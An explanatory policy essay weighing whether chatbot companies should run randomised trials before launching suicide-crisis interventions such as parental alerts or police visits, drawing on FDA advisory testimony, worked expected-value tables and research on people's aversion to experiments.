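The main state chatbot laws do not require companies to run a randomised trial before launching a crisis intervention, and most platforms fall outside the device rules that might lead to one. Legislators could add this requirement, the FDA could apply device rules to these platforms, or a company could adopt it as its own policy. Supporters of requiring trials mostly worry about harm that nobody would notice without a comparison group, and opponents mostly worry about users who would go without help until the results came in.

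### Harm that nobody notices

Well-intended mental health interventions can fail or cause harm. Psychological debriefing, in which people talk through a traumatic event soon after it happens, spread widely before randomised trials found that a single session did not prevent post-traumatic stress disorder and might make it more likely. In the trial by Simon and colleagues, patients offered online skills training harmed themselves more often than patients offered nothing extra.

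Even an encouraging message can backfire. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in which the education company Pearson randomly gave schools versions of its software with or without encouraging messages. Students who got no encouragement attempted more problems. Without the test, Pearson might well have added the messages for everyone.

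At the FDA's advisory meeting in November 2025, Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen called for rigorous clinical trials of any AI therapy tool. According to the FDA's summary, Diana Zuckerman said makers of AI mental health devices should have to run randomised trials.

These examples show that harm is possible, but not how likely it is. The trials of messages encouraging people to contact a helpline found a small benefit or none, and no clear sign of harm. The possible harm also differs greatly between responses, so it would be hard to defend a rule that required the same evidence for showing a banner as for sending the police.

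An undetected harm is more serious on a large platform. In Simon's trial, the increase in self-harm was roughly eight people per 1,000 over 18 months. If a platform offered a similar intervention to a million flagged users with the same result, about 8,000 more people would harm themselves. Staff reading individual cases would be unlikely to notice the increase, because about 31 in every 1,000 users would have harmed themselves anyway.

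A large user base multiplies an intervention's benefits as well as its harms, so scale alone is not a reason to delay launch. But scale makes a trial more valuable, because the result applies to more people, and easier to run, because the company can recruit enough participants quickly.

### Programmes that stay once launched

Nearly a decade after Facebook began automated detection, its parent company does not appear to have published any outcomes. Abrams told the FDA's advisers that the agency too often approves products first and evaluates the problems later.

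*Strengthening research preparedness for crises* (2025), a study of Norwegian government agencies, reported that the agencies found it easier to roll out large-scale programmes with uncertain effects than to introduce them gradually so that researchers could study them. Policymakers wanted to show that they could act. A company facing lawsuits over users' deaths has a similar motive. Withdrawing an alert may also be harder than launching it, because if a user died a month later, the family's lawyers would ask why the company had switched it off.

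Organisations sometimes withdraw a programme, but Samaritans dropped Radar because of privacy complaints, not evidence about outcomes. Germany removes health apps from its list because its rules set a deadline for proving a benefit. The German example suggests a company could launch first, as long as it had to finish a trial by a fixed date and a regulator could remove the product if it failed.

### The comparison with clinics

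A platform's suicide-risk classifier would probably count as a medical device if a hospital bought it to monitor patients, and its maker would need evidence before selling it. A chatbot user faces the same danger from a missed crisis, often with no clinician to notice the mistake. Barnett and Torous took this view when they asked Facebook to meet the standards of clinical research. Sneha Dave, director of the patient group Generation Patient, asked the FDA to regulate AI companions as devices because they often act as mental health support without evidence that they are safe or effective.

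Toomey would reply that a platform is more like a worried bystander than a doctor, but a better reply is that device regulators do not always require a trial either. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the agency's August 2026 discussion paper, notes that the FDA does not suggest every generative AI device would need a prospective trial. For some products, clinicians could judge how the software handled real cases, using a scoring guide and pass mark the maker had set in advance. The comparison with clinics therefore supports requiring evidence, but not necessarily a randomised trial for every feature.

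Suicide-risk screening is the closest medical precedent. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that assesses preventive care for people without recognised symptoms, found too little evidence to weigh the benefits of screening for suicide risk in primary care against the harms. It reached this conclusion for children and adolescents in 2022 and for adults in 2023. In the same reviews, it recommended depression screening for adolescents aged 12 to 18 and for adults, where the evidence was better.

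A doctor can ask structured questions, talk through the answers, arrange treatment and see the patient again. If the panel could not establish that screening does more good than harm even with those advantages, a platform should not assume that scanning conversations does.

However, the task force did not advise against screening. Many US clinics ask about suicidal thoughts anyway, often because a standard depression questionnaire includes the question. A company could fairly object that its critics want to hold it to a standard that clinics do not meet. This objection is stronger for a banner than for an alert to a parent, because a doctor who sees a worrying answer can talk to the patient before involving anyone else.

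### What a delay costs

If a response prevents suicide attempts, people will be hurt while the company waits for proof that it works. Facebook and Toomey both made versions of this argument. Grace Chang, whose company Kintsugi is developing a test for signs of depression in people's voices, asked regulators for faster processes so that promising tools could reach patients without unnecessary delay.

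The effect of delaying a launch depends on whether the new response reduces or increases suicide attempts. Suppose a platform flags 100,000 people a month, and 2% of them later attempt suicide. That makes 2,000 expected attempts among each month's users, or 12,000 among those flagged during a six-month delay. Compared with launching immediately, the delay would result in 1,200 more attempts if the new response reduces attempts by 10%, and 1,200 fewer if it increases them by 10%.

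The two figures balance only if benefit and harm are equally likely, and if the company would otherwise have withdrawn a harmful response after six months. Without a trial, it might never discover the harm. Each month that the harmful programme ran would add 200 attempts, which comes to 12,000 over five years. For benefits and harms of equal size, waiting is the better choice when:

*chance of harm × months a harmful programme would run > chance of benefit × months of delay*

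Suppose planners think there is a 60% chance that the response helps, a 10% chance that it harms and a 30% chance that it does nothing. A six-month delay would then mean 720 preventable attempts on average, or 60% of 1,200. The delay would be worthwhile only if a harmful programme would otherwise have run for more than three years.

Six months is also optimistic. A trial that could detect a 10% fall in the attempt rate, from 2% to 1.8%, would need about 146,000 people. This platform could enrol them in about six weeks, but counting attempts over a year would require a year of follow-up. With time for analysis, the delay would be about 15 months. On the same odds, waiting would be justified only if a harmful programme would otherwise have run for more than seven and a half years.

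A randomised rollout largely avoids this drawback. At launch, the company gives the new response to a random half of flagged users and the existing response to the other half. If the new response works, many people benefit immediately, and if it does harm, the company can detect this by comparing the two groups.

The table compares three options over five years. Each figure is the expected number of attempts prevented, relative to keeping the existing response. In the second and third options, the company has results after 15 months, then gives the new response to everyone if it helps or drops it if it harms.

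| Chance that the response helps / harms | Launch to everyone, no trial | Trial first, then decide | Half of users at first, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 10% | 6,000 | 5,400 | 6,150 |
| 30% / 30% | 0 | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| 10% / 30% | 2,400 more attempts | 900 | 600 |

When the response will probably help, launching without a trial does better than holding a trial first, and the randomised rollout does slightly better than either. When harm is more likely than benefit, the best option is to expose as few people as possible until the results are in. Nobody knows which row of the table describes alerts to parents or police visits. The randomised rollout is never far from the best option in the table, so it is a good choice for a company that is unsure how likely the response is to help or harm.

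The table leaves out the small effect on people in the trial that precedes a launch. It also counts only attempts, so it omits frightened parents, lost trust and injuries during wellness checks. Including these harms would make an untested launch look worse, especially if many flags are mistaken.

The standard of proof also matters. The table assumes that the company keeps the response if the group receiving it has fewer attempts. With 146,000 participants and a true benefit of 10%, this rule would lead to the right decision more than 99% of the time. But the same trial has only an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If a regulator allowed only responses with a significant benefit, it would reject a fifth of the responses that prevent 10% of attempts. In the table's first row, requiring significance would reduce the figure for a trial before launch from 5,400 to 4,320.

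### Crisis lines and other measures that spread without trials

One argument against requiring trials is that a company with a sensible response to an obvious need should offer it and improve it along the way. Samaritans opened its helpline in London in 1953, and similar services spread around the world without waiting for randomised trials. Few people would now say they should have waited. Seat belts also became standard without a trial that randomly assigned some drivers to go without them.

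Seat belts are a weak comparison because their effect is large and how they work is easy to see. Notifying a friend could help one user and humiliate another, and a company cannot tell from ordinary experience which happens more often.

Helplines are a closer comparison, but callers choose to phone them and can hang up. A company that alerts a parent or the police acts on someone who may not want it to. Helplines also show how a lack of early trials can leave basic questions unanswered. More than 70 years after the first ones opened, researchers still know little about how far a call reduces the risk of a suicide attempt in the following weeks. Now that helplines are an expected part of care, a trial that denied people access to one would be very difficult to run.

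### Models that change before the trial ends

An AI company would probably replace its chatbot's underlying model at least once during a 15-month trial, so the results could apply to a product that no longer existed. Nicholas Jacobson, Therabot's developer, told the FDA's advisers that regulation should account for how quickly models change.

This objection is strongest for responses the chatbot writes itself. A notice that asks a friend to check in can stay the same whichever model is running, and a new model does not change how police behave at someone's door. A new model may change which users the system flags, but the company can check this with labelled conversations much faster than it could run a new trial.

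Patricia Arean, a former division director at the US National Institute of Mental Health, suggested that experts check during a therapy chatbot's trial that it still delivers the intended therapy as the model changes, and that researchers test any new therapeutic strategy in a separate trial. She also recommended studies that combine controlled testing with testing in ordinary use, to get evidence sooner. Abrams wanted makers to analyse how their models drift before the FDA authorises them.

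Rapid change is also a reason to doubt the company's own assurances. If a product changes too fast for trial results to apply to the current version, last year's internal safety tests are little evidence of its safety either.

### Withholding a response from someone in danger

A company would find it very hard to tell a bereaved family that it had recognised the danger, had an alert ready and withheld it at random as part of a trial. Many people would consider this worse than having no alert at all, because the company knew that a particular person was in danger and could have acted.

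One objection to requiring a trial is that it could withhold an alert from someone the alert would have saved. The company needs the trial because it does not know in advance whether the alert would save that person. People in the comparison group would still get the existing response, and if the company delayed the feature instead, nobody would get the alert. The objection is strongest when someone appears to be in immediate danger. In such cases, a trial could compare two active responses, such as a police visit and an immediate call from a trained counsellor.

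Research suggests that part of the discomfort with trials comes from the idea of an experiment rather than what happens to the people in it. Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 people. In the first, participants read about a hospital director who wanted doctors to follow standard steps to prevent infections. Some read that the director had the steps printed on doctors' badges, others that he put up posters, and others that he randomly assigned patients to one or the other. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badges scored 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

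None of the scenarios mentioned whether the patients had consented. In the four studies where Meyer and colleagues coded participants' comments, 18% of people who read about an experiment complained about missing consent or notice. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a new policy did, although the policy was just as untested and applied to everyone.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) dispute this interpretation in *Experimentation Aversion*, arguing that people do not dislike an experiment more than its worse option. For example, someone who thinks posters work better than badges may dislike the experiment only because half the patients get badges. Dietvorst and colleagues report that correcting a statistical problem removed the effect in all seven of the original scenarios they tested.

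In *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials* (2024), Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,149 US clinicians and 2,909 laypeople, and compared each participant's rating of a trial with their rating of their least favourite option in it. Depending on the scenario, 28% to 57% rated the trial below both of the options it compared, while 6% to 35% rated it above both. Clinicians were often averse too, so a company cannot assume that its medical advisers will welcome a trial.

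People's aversion to trials was weakest for new COVID-19 drugs and vaccines. Vogt and colleagues had suggested beforehand that people object partly because they think experts already know what works, which nobody could assume about treatments for a new disease. If that is right, a company could reduce objections to a trial by saying that it does not know whether its alerts help, but it would then have to stop advertising them as proven protection.

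It is unclear how general experiment aversion is. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* reports on a team that checked the original findings and came to doubt them. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the team reproduced the effect when it repeated the original study exactly. The team changed so many details at once in its six other versions that nobody can tell why the effect weakened.

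People's moral judgments may also differ from their choices. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans about a programme that helps poor households replace old refrigerators. Only 39% judged an experiment to be the most moral way to choose between two versions of the programme. In a separate study, each participant's choice had a chance of deciding what happened to 200 real households, and 72% chose the experiment. Among 75 policymakers and practitioners, 67% chose it.

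The separate study is limited as a guide to crisis interventions because its participants could earn money by using what the experiment revealed, and because it involved a refrigerator rather than a suicide alert. The result still suggests that many people will accept an experiment when they see a use for the answer. The 2019 paper warned, in a passage that Aarhus University quotes, that policymakers who expect objections might skip trials or run them in secret. A secret trial of a crisis response would be the worst choice for a company, because the secrecy would be a breach of trust, while the design alone would only be debatable.

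### Rules that companies can sidestep

If the law required trials only for medical devices, a company could avoid them by dropping the feature or denying that it has a medical purpose. Facebook has done something like both, leaving the EU out of its programme and later adding its notice about diagnosis and treatment.

In its letter *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, says that if a small difference in how a maker characterises its product leads to much heavier requirements, the maker may design around the boundary between categories instead of the risk. For crisis interventions, the worst case would be a platform that keeps talking to suicidal users but stops trying to recognise them.

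State laws already limit companies' ability to avoid trials by dropping crisis features, because companies with companion chatbots must refer suicidal users to a crisis service. Companies could still drop most alerts to relatives, but that would be a loss only if the alerts work. The risk that companies will drop untested features is therefore a weak argument against requiring trials.

The second loophole is harder to close under device law, but a legislature could base the requirement on what a system does. For example, it could require a trial from any company whose software leads it to contact a relative or the police, regardless of how the company describes the product or what disclaimers it adds.

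If trials were required before launch, small companies might drop crisis features because they could not afford a trial or find enough participants. A trial with 146,000 people is realistic for ChatGPT but impossible for an app with 20,000 users. Requiring the same trial of both would leave crisis features to the largest companies. Small companies could pool their users in a joint trial, or use a response that a larger platform had already tested.

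### What people told the FDA

The 2025 advisory meeting and the 2026 discussion paper both concerned medical devices, not the crisis features of general-purpose chatbots. The arguments were much the same. The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments that gave widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

Zuckerman objected to the distinction between wellness tools and mental health devices because a vulnerable user can quickly move from a mild problem to a crisis. She wanted the FDA to stop using the 510(k) route for AI mental health devices and doubted that an understaffed agency could monitor them after release.

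Abrams would keep autonomous therapy tools away from children until trials show they are safe and effective in adults. He also warned that companies might use FDA authorisation as a defence when harmed customers sue. His concern is reasonable because the US Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval blocks many claims for damages under state law. A review based on weak evidence could therefore leave users worse off than no review.

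Thomas Hull, a psychologist at Slingshot AI, opposed overly prescriptive new rules for wellness products. He said the FDA's existing policies dealt with the main risks, and that well-designed products such as Slingshot's app Ash could bring benefits at low risk. When Torous asked how Slingshot separated wellness from medical use, Hull pointed to repeated notices that Ash cannot diagnose anyone and that users should also have professional care. Zuckerman thought people who avoid therapy were unlikely to heed these notices.

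Slingshot has a commercial interest in this position, though it has published more about its product's missed cases than most companies have. Its study of Ash's real conversations did not test whether those conversations made users safer, so it does not show that trials are unnecessary.

Jacobson took a position between the two sides. In his randomised trial of Therabot, users' symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders improved, but he warned the FDA against approving such products only on prescription or for one diagnosis at a time. He wanted the agency to support systems built for mental health, with expert-reviewed training material, several layers of safety checks, human oversight and monitoring after release. His own early models, trained on online support forums and therapy transcripts, had given unsafe or ineffective replies.

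In the Therabot trial, staff checked every message in near real time and stepped in when necessary. The results therefore apply to a chatbot supervised by staff. A platform with a billion users could not supervise every conversation this way, so it would need its own evidence.

Celi and Hilel, the two MIT speakers who asked for outside testing access, argued that a single review cannot keep up with products that change constantly. Hilel said outside testing looks for failures in rare and difficult situations. It would complement a trial, which measures average effects and can easily miss rare failures.

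The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and AI developers, asked for requirements that rise gradually with risk. It supports rigorous evaluation but wants it to focus on specific tasks, such as recognising when to escalate a case. It also asked the FDA to consider both unnecessary escalations and failures to escalate people who need care. That is good advice for crisis interventions, because a company that measures only missed cases can improve its score by escalating more cases.

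Companies were less flexible about duties after launch. MedTech Dive reported that when the FDA asked separately how to monitor AI devices in use, patients wanted stronger reporting, while device makers wanted the agency to rely on its existing rules. Their answers matter because the FDA has raised the idea of accepting more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency may need new legal powers for the monitoring, while its proposals for review before launch appear to fit within existing processes. The FDA could therefore lower the evidence it requires before launch without having the power to enforce the monitoring meant to make up for it.
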